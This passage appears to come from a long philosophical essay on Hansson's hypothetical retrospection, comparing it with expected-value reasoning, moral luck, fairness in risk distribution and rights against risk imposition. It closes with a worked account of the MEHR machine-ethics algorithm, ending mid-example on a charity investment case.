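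Bernard Williams attacked Rawls's rule in his 1976 essay "Moral Luck" (the website Information Philosopher reproduces a later version). Rawls thought that his rule left open how cautious a person should be. Williams replies that someone answerable to their later self is like a trustee, who may not gamble with children's money even if the children would receive all the winnings. Such a person would have to be cautious with almost everything they have.

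Williams's main objection is that a person's choices shape the self who later judges them. A graduate who could become either a monk or a barrister, for example, might come to value silence in the first life and winning in the second. If he judges each life by the preferences he would have while living it, he is using two different standards. He could use a single standard by judging both lives by the preferences he has now, but Williams doubts that this standard is necessarily the relevant one. Hansson keeps the agent's present values fixed, which is a solution Williams had already considered and found inadequate.

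Hansson's reasons for holding moral values fixed don't settle the graduate's problem, which mostly concerns what he will enjoy and care about. Hansson lets him consider how he expects those things to change. That helps him imagine each life accurately, but it doesn't give him a common scale for comparing them.

Williams goes further and claims that some choices can be justified only by how they turn out. In his example, a painter loosely based on Gauguin leaves people who have serious claims on him so that he can devote himself to art. He cannot know beforehand whether he has the talent. Williams argues that if the painter succeeds, he has a basis for thinking that he was justified, and if he fails as a painter, he has none. If an injury on the way to Tahiti stops him from ever painting, his sacrifice was for nothing, but the injury doesn't prove him wrong, because he never finds out whether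 he could have succeeded.

In hypothetical retrospection, success makes no such difference. If Gauguin wronged his family by leaving them for a small chance of becoming a great painter, he can't defend himself by pointing to the paintings, since he didn't know he would paint them. If the chance was good enough to justify leaving, he can defend his choice even if he turns out to have no talent.

Hansson and Williams disagree less than they seem to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* notes that Williams's argument starts from rational justification, not moral justification. Williams also accepts that a successful Gauguin may have no way to justify himself to the people he hurt. Hansson seems to be right about what Gauguin owed them, because an abandoned child has the same complaint whether or not the paintings are any good. Williams is more convincing about how Gauguin will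 see his own life, since a man who has built everything around painting is unlikely to be consoled, if he fails, by having estimated the odds correctly. Even sympathetic readers have had trouble stating Williams's argument. *Gauguin's Lucky Escape* sets out six interpretations and finds none completely convincing.

Williams also describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams calls *agent-regret*, which a passenger beside him will not, and Williams thinks it would be a kind of insanity never to feel it. Anyone determined to avoid all risk of that feeling could never drive. Hansson's question is whether the driver did anything wrong. If he had checked his brakes and was driving carefully, he can defend having driven that day without thinking that he ought to feel better.

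### Regret that the agent can foresee

So far the agent has only known that she might regret her choice. Lloyd Humberstone (1980) and Paul Weirich (1981) each argued that an agent can rationally do something she knows she will regret. Hansson says their arguments differ and finds both convincing.

Jill, the physician choosing between three drugs, would be in this position if she were going to learn next week whether drug B or drug C was the cure. She could already be sure that she would then wish she had prescribed the cure, although drug A is the right choice today.

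Hansson accepts Humberstone and Weirich's conclusion and asks the agent to predict something other than regret, namely whether she will condemn the choice when she judges it by her present information and values. This excludes regret that comes from something she learns later, as in Jill's case, and regret that comes from a change in what she cares about. If she still expects to condemn the choice, she has a good reason not to make it.

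Sometimes learning what she has chosen is enough to give an agent reason for regret. Pruss (2025), in *An immediate regret principle*, considers the principle that a decision is irrational if merely learning that you have made it would make regret rational. He finds this plausible but points out that in some cases a person will have regrets whatever she does. For example, suppose a very reliable predictor has put money in whichever of two boxes it expected you to leave behind. As soon as you choose one box, you have reason to think that the money is in the other. If you had no idea beforehand which box you would choose, you had no reason to prefer either, so you did nothing wrong by Hansson's standard. It is less clear how his standard applies if you were already leaning towards one box, because then you knew something about where the money was.

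### Being glad about a bad decision

Expecting to be glad about a choice can be as misleading as expecting to regret it. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) describes a fourteen-year-old girl who is considering having a baby. She knows that it would make her education harder and that she would be a better mother later. But she also knows that she would love the child and would not wish she had waited, so she concludes that she should have the baby now.

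Harman thinks the girl is right about how she will feel, and that the feeling will be reasonable, because a mother can prefer that her child exists while accepting that her life would have gone better if she had waited. The mistake is to treat this later preference as a reason now. The preference will be reasonable because she will love a particular child, but that child doesn't exist yet, so she doesn't love him now.

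Harman makes the same argument about parents deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant. If they decide against it, they will probably love the deaf adult he becomes and be glad that he is who he is. But they do not yet love him as that adult, so their future gladness can't justify the decision. Harman also claims that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, which she acknowledges is controversial, but her criticism of the parents' reasoning does not depend on that claim.

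In both cases, the agent would probably be glad whichever way she chose. If the girl waits until her twenties, she will love the child she has then and be glad that she waited. It doesn't help to ask which choice she would be *more* glad about, because a person can be more glad about the worse decision. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is only just coping. A fifth child would make life considerably worse for her and the other four. But if she had one, she would find the thought of that child not existing unbearable, whereas if she didn't, she would feel only mild satisfaction at having been prudent.

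Harman accepts some reasoning of this kind. For example, when choosing between working on a paper and going to a film, she expects to be glad tomorrow if she works. She will be glad because working is the better choice, so her future gladness is good evidence that she should work.

The fourteen-year-old already knows how she will feel, so keeping her information fixed doesn't change how she judges the decision. Keeping her values fixed can change it, because she then has to judge by what she cares about now. But Hansson fixes only moral values, and love for a child is not obviously a moral value, so she could argue that he allows her to count it.

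If she counts her love for the child, she has to count it on both sides. She is comparing having a baby now with waiting, and if she waits, she will probably have a child she loves just as much. The options still differ in her education and in how well she could look after a child, and these differences favour waiting. So Hansson can answer Harman, but he needs the comparison with the alternatives as well as the fixed values.

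Harman leaves open whether regret can mislead in the same way, so that someone reasonably regrets a decision that was right and turned out for the best. If it can, that would be a further problem for anyone who tries to avoid regret, but not for Hansson, who does not judge a choice by how the person later feels about it.

### When the agent expects her values to improve

Holding the agent's values fixed is a more serious problem if she expects them to improve. Suppose a prison official must decide whether to sign a twenty-year contract for isolation cells. He considers solitary confinement an acceptable punishment. Next month he starts a year of work on the prison wings, and he has noticed that nearly all the colleagues who have done this came back thinking that isolation is cruel. He expects to reach the same view.

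His colleagues may have learned facts that he doesn't know, such as what isolation does to prisoners after a few months. If so, their change of mind is evidence, and he already knows about it, so Hansson's restriction on information doesn't prevent him from using it. Before he signs, he can find out what they saw.

Now suppose he knows all the facts and expects only his values to change. If he thinks a year on the wings makes people better judges of cruelty, he can already give his future opinion some weight, like the person who expects hospital work to teach her about suffering. He could ask for a two-year contract, which would cost more but let him change his mind.

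But he may think that his colleagues have gone soft. Then neither his present values nor Hansson's procedure gives him a reason to listen to them. If they are right about isolation, he will sign a cruel contract and find it acceptable from every future he imagines. A slaveholder who expected and dreaded being converted by life among abolitionists would be in the same position.

Telling people to defer to whatever values they will have later would be no better. The young doctor who expects a private clinic to make her indifferent to poor patients would then have to approve of turning them away. Telling people to defer only when their values will improve would not fix the cases of the official and the slaveholder. Each can judge the change only by his present values, so he would say that his values are about to get worse.

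Holding the agent's values fixed also works against Hansson's own aim, which is to find a decision that the agent will still consider acceptable when she actually looks back on it. If the official signs and is appalled a year later, his real judgement will differ from the one he imagined. Hansson says that holding values fixed should not complicate matters in practice, because it is difficult to imagine how one would reason with different values. But the official would not find this very difficult, since he could ask his colleagues.

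## When does it disagree with maximising expected value?

The factory owner could also have chosen between the alarm and the sprinklers by maximising expected value. In the version where the alarm would not save the two people on the top floor, a 2% chance of a fire means an average of 0.04 deaths with the alarm. The sprinklers would save both people, but keeping the old presses would mean about two crushed hands. If he counts a death as 20 times as bad as a crushed hand, the expected harm is equivalent to 0.8 crushed hands with the alarm and 2 with the sprinklers, so he installs the alarm. If faulty wiring raises the chance of a fire to 40%, the expected harm with the alarm rises to the equivalent of 16 crushed hands, so he installs the sprinklers.

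He made the same two choices by hypothetical retrospection. The two methods would lead to different choices only if he thought a death was less than 2.5 times as bad as a crushed hand, or more than 50 times as bad. Hansson accepts that expected values are often an important guide when someone can calculate them meaningfully, but he denies that they settle every case.

### The case for averaging

Expected utility is appealing partly because it keeps people from undoing their own plans. A woman who shows the common ratio effect might prefer a certain 3,000 euros to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Suppose she has a 25% chance of winning a draw, and the winner may choose between the certain 3,000 and the 80% chance of 4,000. Before the draw, she plans to go for the 4,000, because she prefers a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. If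 she wins, she wants the certain 3,000 instead, even though her plan already allowed for winning. She might therefore have paid a lawyer to bind her to the plan and then paid him again to release her from it.

Someone who maximises expected utility never gets into this position. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, notes that neoclassical economists use the theory to prescribe choices as well as to explain and predict them, and this kind of argument supports the prescriptive use. The argument applies even to a choice the woman makes once in her life, but it doesn't tell her what to value. A minister who thinks one accident with a hundred deaths is worse than a hundred separate deaths can meet all the consistency conditions, as long as her utilities reflect this view.

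Hansson (2004) says in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that defenders of expected value most often appeal to the long run. He imagines a region that expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. If the deaths are largely independent, chance moves the yearly total by around 20 in either direction, which is small compared with the difference of 100. A government that makes seat belts compulsory can therefore be almost certain that fewer people will die.

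Hypothetical retrospection gives the same advice. A minister who left seat belts optional would have to look back on about 100 additional deaths. Hansson calls this a strong argument for the law, given the aim of reducing deaths. Someone who thinks the state should not protect adults from themselves would accept the arithmetic but reject that aim.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist John Harsanyi argued from impartiality by imagining people who choose a society without knowing who they would be in it. He assumed that each chooser was equally likely to be any of its members, so if a fifth of the population would be migrant workers, each has a 20% chance of being one. A chooser's expected utility is then the average utility of everyone in the society, so she picks the society with the highest average. None of its members can complain that she gave their interests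 less weight than anyone else's.

Risk analysts usually count every death equally, multiply each by its probability, add up the results for everyone affected and look for the option with the lowest total. Hansson attacks this rule, but he admits in a footnote that expected utility theory doesn't itself require anyone to count deaths this way.

### One choice or thousands

Hansson limits the agreement over seat belts to large numbers of similar events. He contrasts these with a single choice between a 0.1% chance of an accident that kills 50 people and a 10% chance of an accident that kills one. The expected deaths are 0.05 and 0.1, so anyone minimising expected deaths must choose the first option. An authority that chose it ten thousand times would see about 500 deaths instead of 1,000. But somebody who chooses only once can't know which option will lead to fewer deaths, and most likely nobody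 will die either way. Hansson sees no compelling reason to maximise expected value in such a case, taken in isolation.

A defender can reply that few choices are isolated. Someone who faces a thousand different small risks can expect good and bad luck to even out across them. Hansson accepts this for regulators, who could reasonably decide to minimise expected harm in all their rules about car safety. He adds that the result may depend on how they group their decisions. Protecting workers from radiation might get one priority when grouped with other uses of radiation and another when grouped with other dangers at work. No grouping can average out a nuclear war, because there may be nobody left to benefit from better luck later.

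These are good objections to the long-run argument, but the argument from consistency doesn't rely on repetition, so it applies even to a single choice. However, it doesn't require anyone to count deaths equally. The long-run argument gives a reason to count deaths, but only to someone who faces many risks. A person who wants to count every death equally in a single decision about a catastrophe therefore also needs a moral argument, such as Harsanyi's.

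### A thousand deaths at once

Under the risk analysts' rule, a 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people will die is as bad as the certain death of one person. Hansson objects that this leaves no room for special caution about disasters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case where such caution would change the decision. A person may want to accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty deaths. The rule forbids this because the expected number of deaths is 0.001 for the first risk and only 0.0005 for the second.

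The caution looks less attractive when many people exercise it. If the owners of 100,000 factories faced this choice and all preferred the risk of a single death, about 100 people would die, in separate accidents. If they all preferred the risk of a disaster, they could expect one accident with fifty deaths. Avoiding disasters would therefore double the expected number of deaths, and it would be hard to explain to the additional families why preventing many deaths in one accident mattered so much.

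Disasters can do harm that separate deaths do not. An explosion that kills fifty people in one village may leave it without a doctor or a school. Someone maximising expected value can count this as a further loss and, if it is large enough, will choose the risk of a single death after all. But she can't give a bad outcome extra weight merely because she is cautious about risk.

Other decision theories allow her to do that. Under a rule John Quiggin introduced in 1982, the agent ranks the outcomes from worst to best and gives each a weight that depends on its rank as well as its probability. A cautious agent might treat a 1 in 100,000 chance of the worst outcome as if it were 3 in 100,000, while leaving a 1 in 1,000 chance as it is. The risk of fifty deaths would then count as 0.0015 deaths and the risk of one death as 0.001, so she would avoid the disaster. But the rule may also lead her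 to abandon her plans halfway, like the woman in the draw.

Hypothetical retrospection permits the caution but does not require it. An owner looking back on fifty deaths can say he chose the option with fewer expected deaths, and one looking back on a single death can say he was trying to prevent something much worse. When thousands of owners face the same choice, I find the first defence much better than the families would find the second, but Hansson's steps do not rank them.

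### After the accident

Hansson also thinks that people abandon expected value as soon as something goes wrong. A company whose plant has exploded hardly ever announces that the explosion was acceptable because its calculations had allowed for one. Its managers either admit that they should have done more or blame somebody else. Accident investigators ask what happened, why it happened and how to prevent it from happening again, not whether an expected utility calculation could justify the accident. Hansson concludes that maximising expected value is unstable in practice, because it seems much less satisfactory after a serious accident than it did before.

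He offers this as an observation and gives no data for it. Even if he is right about how people behave, they may have other reasons. A manager who talked about averages while rescuers were still digging would sound callous, and his lawyers would probably have told him to say nothing. Investigators would look for the causes of an accident even if everyone agreed that the plant had been worth building, because an accident is new evidence about how likely such accidents are.

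The people who condemn the company may also be making a mistake. The students who read about the bypass operation thought less of the physician's reasoning when the patient died, although the odds were the same. If newspapers and bereaved families reason this way, they are judging badly, and a good decision rule should not reflect their error. Hansson can hardly disagree, since he tells the agent to judge her choice only by what she knew at the time. By that standard, if a company had estimated the risk honestly and had good reason to take it, the explosion would not show that it chose wrongly.

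People sometimes accept a defence based on odds. A surgeon who has lost a patient can tell the family that the operation carried an 8% risk, that it offered a longer life with less pain, and that the patient chose it knowing this. Many families would accept that. Far fewer would accept a company's explanation that it left out a safety valve because the expected cost of the deaths was lower than the price of the valve. The patient agreed to a risk he hoped to gain from, whereas the company risked its workers' lives to save money. After an accident, people may therefore be objecting to how the company treated its workers rather than to its use of averages.

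Hansson's procedure is not completely stable either, since he doubts that an agent can always find an option she could fully defend after an accident. He shortens the procedure for risk managers to "make a decision that you can defend also if an accident happens". This rule would stop a building owner from locking the emergency exit, but it is less helpful to an owner who installed a reasonable alarm and still has to face the families of two people who died on the top floor.

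### Who takes the risk and who gains

Adding up risks and benefits ignores who bears the risks and who receives the benefits. Hansson describes a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefit to the country outweighs its harm to health. The people who live next to it bear all the health risk but receive only a small share of the benefit. An analyst who looks only at the totals will approve of the factory, just as she would if the neighbours owned it and kept all the profits.

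Hansson's hardest case is a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only repairman, who will fix the leak but has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 people living nearby a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the gas is released. Hansson agrees that sending the repairman is a fairly safe way to keep the number of deaths down. But he argues that a rational manager may still refuse to send him, because doing so would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

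Harsanyi's argument supports sending him. If the repairman and the 10,000 neighbours had to choose a policy without knowing which of them would be the repairman, each would have about a 1 in 11,000 chance of dying under a policy of sending him and a 1 in 1,000 chance under a policy of releasing the gas, so they would all vote to send him. But the repairman never took part in such a vote, and he knows that he is the repairman. The argument also applies equally to a repairman who volunteers and one whom the manager forces through the door.

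Fairness seems more persuasive when it adds fewer expected deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares exposing one person to a 90% chance of death with exposing each of a hundred people to a 1% chance. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so someone who minimises them has to choose the 90% risk to one person. Many people would gladly accept the extra 0.1 expected deaths to avoid singling somebody out. In the gas leak, sparing the repairman adds about nine expected deaths, which is much harder to justify to the neighbours. *What is a fair distribution of risk?*, a chapter from 2012, treats this as the central difficulty, since people want both to reduce risks and to share them fairly, and the two aims partly conflict.

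*Contractualists*, who think that an act must be justifiable to each person it affects, disagree about when to make the comparison. Some consider each person's chances beforehand, so that a neighbour can object only to a 0.1% risk. Others consider how things turn out for each person, so that a neighbour who dies has as strong a complaint as the repairman would. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends the second approach as a serious option, but has to answer the objection that it would forbid many valuable activities, because almost anything that millions of people do will kill somebody.

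Hansson's procedure combines elements of both. The manager imagines facing the neighbour's family after her death, but he may tell them how small the risk to her was when he chose. He must also imagine telling the repairman's family that he sent him to an almost certain death. Hansson gives no formula for deciding which conversation is worse. If the manager can't fully defend either choice, he is in one of Hansson's dilemmas and has to take the option he finds more defensible.

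A defender of expected value could count unfairness as a further loss, for example when one person bears nearly all the danger. She could also give more weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Both changes would bring her closer to Hansson's judgements, but she would have to give up the analysts' simple rule and decide how many deaths a given amount of unfairness is worth.

### Does uncertainty leave more freedom?

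A physician is choosing between two drugs that differ only in their chance of curing her patient, which is 70% for drug A and 80% for drug B. By the principle that Hansson calls uncertainty transduction, she has more freedom to choose between them if those figures are unreliable.

Uncertainty about cure rates need not change the choice of a doctor who maximises expected value. Suppose drug A is estimated to cure 70% of patients and drug B 80%, but each estimate could be ten percentage points too high or too low, with both errors equally likely. Drug A then cures 60% or 80% of patients and drug B cures 70% or 90%. The averages are still 70% and 80%, so she should prescribe drug B. Hansson anticipates this objection and says that uncertainty weakens an argument from probability even when it gives no reason to raise or lower the estimate.

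The expected-value reasoner can explain part of what Hansson has noticed. When figures come from small or poorly run trials, a sensible physician doesn't fully trust them. She may know that similar drugs usually cure about 75% of patients and conclude that the true figures are probably closer to 74% and 76%. Drug B is still the better choice, but a slightly lower price or a milder side effect could now be enough to make her choose drug A. So in practice, poor evidence often does leave her free to consider other things.

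Hansson's principle is harder to accept in his own example, which excludes such differences. If the patient asks why he is not getting the drug that is more likely to cure him, uncertainty about the figures is a poor answer, because they are the best available and they favour drug B. Hansson is more convincing about blame. A physician who prescribes drug A when the evidence is weak has done something much less serious than one who ignores a large and reliable trial.

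Hansson also applies the idea to clinical trials, in which researchers assign patients to treatments at random. He cites an influential view that this is permissible because nobody yet knows which treatment is better. An expected-value reasoner can approve of a trial even when early results slightly favour one drug, because the knowledge will help future patients. That justifies the trial to society, but it may not satisfy a patient who gets the drug with the lower estimate. The researchers could give Hansson's reason to her directly.

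Uncertainty can also narrow the range of permissible choices. A manufacturer who doesn't know whether a new solvent is poisonous should be more careful about releasing it into a river than one who has good evidence that it is harmless. Hansson can allow for this because he says only that uncertainty *generally* widens the range. If it always did, a manufacturer could gain more freedom by not running tests. Hansson's requirement that the agent's beliefs be justified helps prevent this, because a manufacturer who could easily have found out whether the solvent was poisonous can't use her ignorance as a defence.

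### A right not to be put at risk

People do not usually think that they may harm one person to bring a larger benefit to another. Hansson extends this to risk by giving everyone a *prima facie* right against it, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. Under the analysts' rule, someone who wants to impose a risk has to show that the total benefits outweigh the total risks. Hansson instead asks for a good reason to expose this particular person to the risk.

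Taken strictly, the right would forbid ordinary life, just as an absolute duty never to risk killing anyone would. Hansson tries several rules for exceptions. Allowing any risk that brings a greater benefit to somebody would be too permissive, because the Swedish factory could then poison its neighbours for other people's profit. Requiring a greater benefit for the person at risk would be too strict, because a woman in Stockholm could stop all the city's traffic on the grounds that strangers' driving does nothing for her.

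Hansson's solution is to allow exchanges of risk, as when drivers accept the danger from each other's cars. He first considers allowing only exchanges of the same risk but finds this too narrow. A man may live next to a factory that makes paint he never uses, and buy medicine from a distant factory whose neighbours use the paint but not the medicine. Each bears a risk from making something the other wants. Hansson therefore permits a risk if it is part of a social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed to it.

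Even this allows too much. Imagine a society in which one class lives in safety while the other does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. The system benefits everybody, but it is plainly unjust. Hansson therefore also requires the system to be equitable, giving each person a fair share of the advantages. His 2007 article on hypothetical retrospection omits this requirement, probably only for brevity, since he included it in 2004 and in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry.

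This answer explains well why people tolerate traffic, but it works less well for those who have little to exchange. People in the twenty-third century can't put anyone alive today at risk, yet they may have to deal with our nuclear waste and a warmer climate. They will also inherit some benefits, such as medicine and roads, but they had no say in the bargain. We also can't easily know what their lives would have been like without that bargain.

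A fair system doesn't settle what each person may do within it, either. Suppose a nurse who has worked a double shift wonders whether she is too tired to drive home. She and other drivers accept the risks they impose on each other, but she can't work out from that how tired is too tired. She will probably compare the danger to others with the trouble of waiting for a bus. This is close to the weighing of risks and benefits that Hansson wanted to replace, although she does it within rules that treat her and the other drivers as equals.

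Other philosophers have looked for different limits on the right. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, argues that a theory of risk must also consider the rights of those who impose risks. On this approach, a ban on driving would need justification because it restricts drivers, even if they and the pedestrians exchange nothing. Endörfer argues that simply prohibiting risky activities that bring large benefits is often indefensible, and that compensation for the resulting harm is likely to be a very important part of any compromise. Hansson's exchange gives a pedestrian whom a careful driver injures only the right to drive. Compensation would give her something for the injury, though it can't help her if she is killed.

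*Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) proposes changing the idea of risk instead of the idea of a right. It separates how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. A careful drive could have the same chance of killing someone as a game of Russian roulette played on a stranger with a ten-million-chamber gun. But for a careful driver to kill someone, something normally has to go wrong, such as a tyre bursting, whereas the gun can stop at the loaded chamber without anything unusual happening. If a right against risk depended on normalcy, it might permit the drive and forbid the game without needing a probability threshold.

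### Can a utilitarian use the procedure?

A utilitarian can use expected value to judge her choice from each viewpoint in hypothetical retrospection, like a physician who defines f as the shortfall in expected value. If she sends the repairman and imagines his funeral, she can say that she expected about ten deaths if she didn't send him, and that she counted his life as much as each of theirs. By her own values, this is a complete defence from every viewpoint.

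Hansson says his framework differs from expected utility maximisation in two ways. People who use it don't have to assign an exact probability to every possible event, or use probabilities as weights in every decision. A utilitarian who wants to do both is still free to do so.

Hansson could exclude the utilitarian by making the right against risk part of the procedure. She would then have to explain why the repairman's right was overridden, and fewer expected deaths would not be a sufficient reason. But the procedure would no longer be open to people with different moral theories, which is what attracted the Manchester group to it. Hansson instead presents the right as one of the arguments a person can use within the framework. He expects that imagining the situation in detail will encourage her to think about the people involved as she would in ordinary life. That may make her doubt that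 she should have sent the repairman, if she pictures his children, but it may also make her more certain, if she pictures the children of the ten neighbours.

The procedure requires her to do more than calculate a total. She has to consider who would die if things went badly, state what she had reason to believe when she chose, and compare her choice with what else she could have done. This could reveal that she had forgotten the neighbours across the river or used a death rate she had no grounds to believe. If she had made no mistake, she would reach the same verdict as before. Hypothetical retrospection restricts the form of a moral argument more than its verdict, and it disagrees with maximising expected value only for someone who already has a reason to care about more than the total.

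## How can a machine apply it to a single choice?

A factory owner can ask himself whether he could defend his choice to the people who worked in the building. For a machine to do the same, a programmer has to replace that question with a test that a computer can run. Kolker and colleagues published the first such test in 2023. Their program compares the possible outcomes of different options in pairs and checks for objections that the agent could not have answered with what she knew when she chose. The group later named the method Machine Ethics Hypothetical Retrospection (MEHR) in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*.

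### An apple or a coin toss

The 2023 paper begins with an example from Hansson's *The Ethics of Risk*. An agent can take an apple or toss a coin. Heads wins her a free holiday in Hawaii, and tails wins nothing. If she tosses the coin and wins, she has nothing to defend. If she loses, she can defend her choice by saying that she had an even chance of something far better than an apple. If she takes the apple, she has no good defence for giving up that chance, so she should toss the coin.

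Kolker and colleagues admit that hardly anything moral is at stake in this example. They use it because one option clearly beats the other and because its outcomes are hard to put numbers on. A holiday is worth more than an apple, but nobody can say how many times more, and someone who would turn down 1,000 apples for a chance of a holiday in Hawaii would probably turn down 1,001.

### What the programmer supplies

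The programmer first describes the situation with a list of statements that can be true or false. In the example, the statements are "the agent has an apple", "she has gambled" and "she has won the holiday", and all three are false at the start. A branch is a series of events, each of which makes one statement true or false with a given probability. In the winning branch, she gambles (probability 1) and then wins the holiday (probability 0.5), so the branch has a probability of 0.5.

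The programmer then enters the moral theories. For a utilitarian theory, she assigns a utility to each statement that matters and sorts the utilities into *utility classes*, ordered by importance. Any gain in a higher class outweighs every possible gain in the classes below it. The holiday has a utility of 1 in the first class and the apple a utility of 1 in the second, so she doesn't have to say how many apples a holiday is worth.

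For a theory of duties, the program takes a list of *forbidden states*, statements that must not become true. If gambling is wrong, the list includes "she has gambled". When outcomes are certain, no benefit can make up for a forbidden state, as one could for a large negative utility. The program checks every event in a branch for forbidden states, so a man who takes his neighbour's car and brings it back washed has still broken the rule against taking it. Kolker and colleagues are less sure how to treat utilities that change along the way. They ask whether a machine may ignore the unhappiness it caused someone if it has compensated him by the end of the branch.

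People still have to do much of the work. Before the program can apply a rule against deception or theft, someone has to decide which statements about a library or a hospital count as either. Hansson's agent looks for the future in which her choice would be hardest to defend, but here the programmer has to do that, because the program does not search for branches. If the programmer forgets that a building might catch fire, the program will not evaluate any choice from a future in which there was a fire.

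She may not know the exact probabilities either, so the program also accepts phrases from a scale that the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent drew up in the 1960s. On this scale, "probable" means 75%, give or take 12 points, and "probably not" means 30%, give or take 10. But the printed algorithms use only one probability for each branch, so they don't show whether the choice would change if the probability were elsewhere in the range.

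### How one outcome attacks another

For every branch, the program starts with the same default argument: given how things stood at the beginning, it was acceptable to choose this option, which led to this outcome with this probability. It then looks for objections from the branches of other options. Let b₁ be a branch of option a₁, and b₂ a branch of option a₂. The argument for b₁ *attacks* the argument for b₂ if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

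1. Did b₂ break a moral principle that b₁ did not?
2. Was a₂ more likely to break that principle than a₁?

The first question picks out a complaint, and the second tests whether the agent can answer it. For example, a delivery robot might take a quiet road and hit a cyclist. Somebody could object that it would have hit nobody on the main road. If a collision was more likely on the main road, the objection fails because the robot's choice was right given the information it had, which is the standard Hansson set.

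For a utilitarian theory, the questions are about how good the outcomes are:

1. Did b₂ have a lower utility than b₁?
2. Did a₂ have a lower expected utility than a₁?

The 2023 paper prints "greater" in both places, which would let a bad outcome attack a good one. This is evidently a slip, because the paper's algorithm and *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* both have the comparison the right way round.

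If there are several utility classes, the program checks them from most to least important until it finds one in which the two branches differ. The branch with less utility in that class is attacked. The attack fails if that branch's option has a higher expected utility in that class or in any more important one.

In the coin example, the agent who took the apple is better off than the one who lost the toss, because neither has a holiday but the first has an apple. The apple branch therefore attacks the losing branch, but the attack fails because tossing the coin had an expected utility of 0.5 in the holiday class and taking the apple had 0. The winning branch also attacks the apple branch, and this attack succeeds because taking the apple offered no chance of a holiday.

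Finally, for each option, the program adds up the probabilities of the branches that were not attacked, then chooses the option with the highest total. Tossing the coin scores 1 and taking the apple scores 0. The 2025 paper instead uses *non-acceptability*, which it calculates from the probabilities of the attacked branches, so a lower score is better.

### The library

Kolker and colleagues tested the program on a university library with an automated search system. A student logs on to revise the night before a test. The other students started revising a month ago, and the system's records show that they all borrowed the same book. The system can recommend the book to her or ignore the records. The others might think it unfair for her to benefit from their borrowing records, particularly if they had to find the book themselves.

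If the system recommends the book, there is a 60% chance that she will read it. She has a 70% chance of passing if she reads it and a 30% chance if she doesn't. There is also a 5% chance that the other students will find out how the system used their records. This gives eight branches for recommending the book and two for ignoring it (pass or fail). Recommending the book raises her chance of passing from 30% to 54% (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54).

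The table shows four of the five tests in the paper, with the scores that follow when every attack counts.

| What matters | Expected utility of recommending | Expected utility of ignoring | Score for recommending | Score for ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing is worth 1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Passing is worth 1, others finding out costs 1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Passing is worth 1, others finding out costs 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.513 | 1 |
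| Passing is worth 1, misusing data is forbidden | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.3 |

In the first test, an attack succeeds against only one branch, where the system ignores the book and the student fails. She can object that a recommendation would have given her a better chance, and there is no counterargument. This branch has a probability of 0.7, so ignoring the book scores 0.3. If the system recommends the book and she fails anyway, the counterargument is that ignoring the book would have made failure more likely.

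The scores don't change if discovery is as bad as passing is good. If discovery has a utility of −5, recommending has a slightly lower expected utility than ignoring, and the attacks reverse direction. The paper mentions attacks only on the branches in which the others find out (total probability 0.05). But its algorithm also produces attacks on the branches in which the student fails and nobody finds out (0.437), because she might have passed without the book. Recommending therefore scores 1 − 0.487 = 0.513.

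The two options are equally good when the penalty for discovery is 4.8. If the penalty is slightly lower, recommending scores 1 and ignoring scores 0.3. If it is slightly higher, recommending scores 0.513 and ignoring scores 1. The expected utilities hardly change between these cases, so a large gap between scores doesn't mean that the choice was clear. The choice in the third test was very close. Kent's "probably not" covers both a 20% and a 30% chance that the student passes without the book. If the chance were 20%, recommending would have an expected utility of 0.25 and ignoring 0.20, so the system should recommend the book after all.

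### Adding a duty

In the last test, Kolker and colleagues add a rule against misusing the other students' data. They suggest it could rest on British data protection law, which requires organisations to use personal data only for specified purposes, or on the doctrine of double effect, a traditional principle that forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. If using the records without consent is bad, the system would be doing something bad in order to help the student.

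Recommending the book is certain to break the rule, so all eight of its branches come under attack and it scores 0. Ignoring the book is certain not to break the rule, but the utilitarian complaint about the student who fails without help still stands. Ignoring therefore scores 0.3, and the machine chooses it because that is the higher score. Neither option is acceptable in every branch, which makes this a dilemma in Hansson's extended sense.

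Combining the theories in this way answers the worry that an absolute duty not to kill would forbid driving a friend to the airport. Suppose the drive has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing a pedestrian. A machine with only that duty would stay at home, because staying would score 1 and driving very slightly less. Now add a utilitarian theory on which driving has the higher expected utility. If the machine stays at home, the friend certainly misses her flight, and the branch in which she catches it attacks that outcome. Staying now scores 0, while driving still loses only 1 in 100 million, so the machine drives without the programmer having to choose a threshold for acceptable risk.

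How attacks combine matters more than the library case suggests. In the printed pseudocode, if two theories attack in opposite directions between the same two branches, the program drops both attacks. For example, utilitarianism favors the branch where the student passes with the book over the one where she fails without it, but the data rule counts against the first branch. With these attacks dropped, ignoring the book scores 1 instead of the 0.3 reported in the paper, though the system ignores the book either way.

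In other cases the choice changes. A program that invests a charity's savings for a year might have three options. It can trade on a confidential tip, which is illegal but certain to earn 10,000 euros. It can put the money in a savings account, which is certain to earn 9,000. Or it can place a bet with an even chance of winning 20,000 or losing 100,000. The program has a utilitarian theory, which counts only the money, and a rule against illegal trading.

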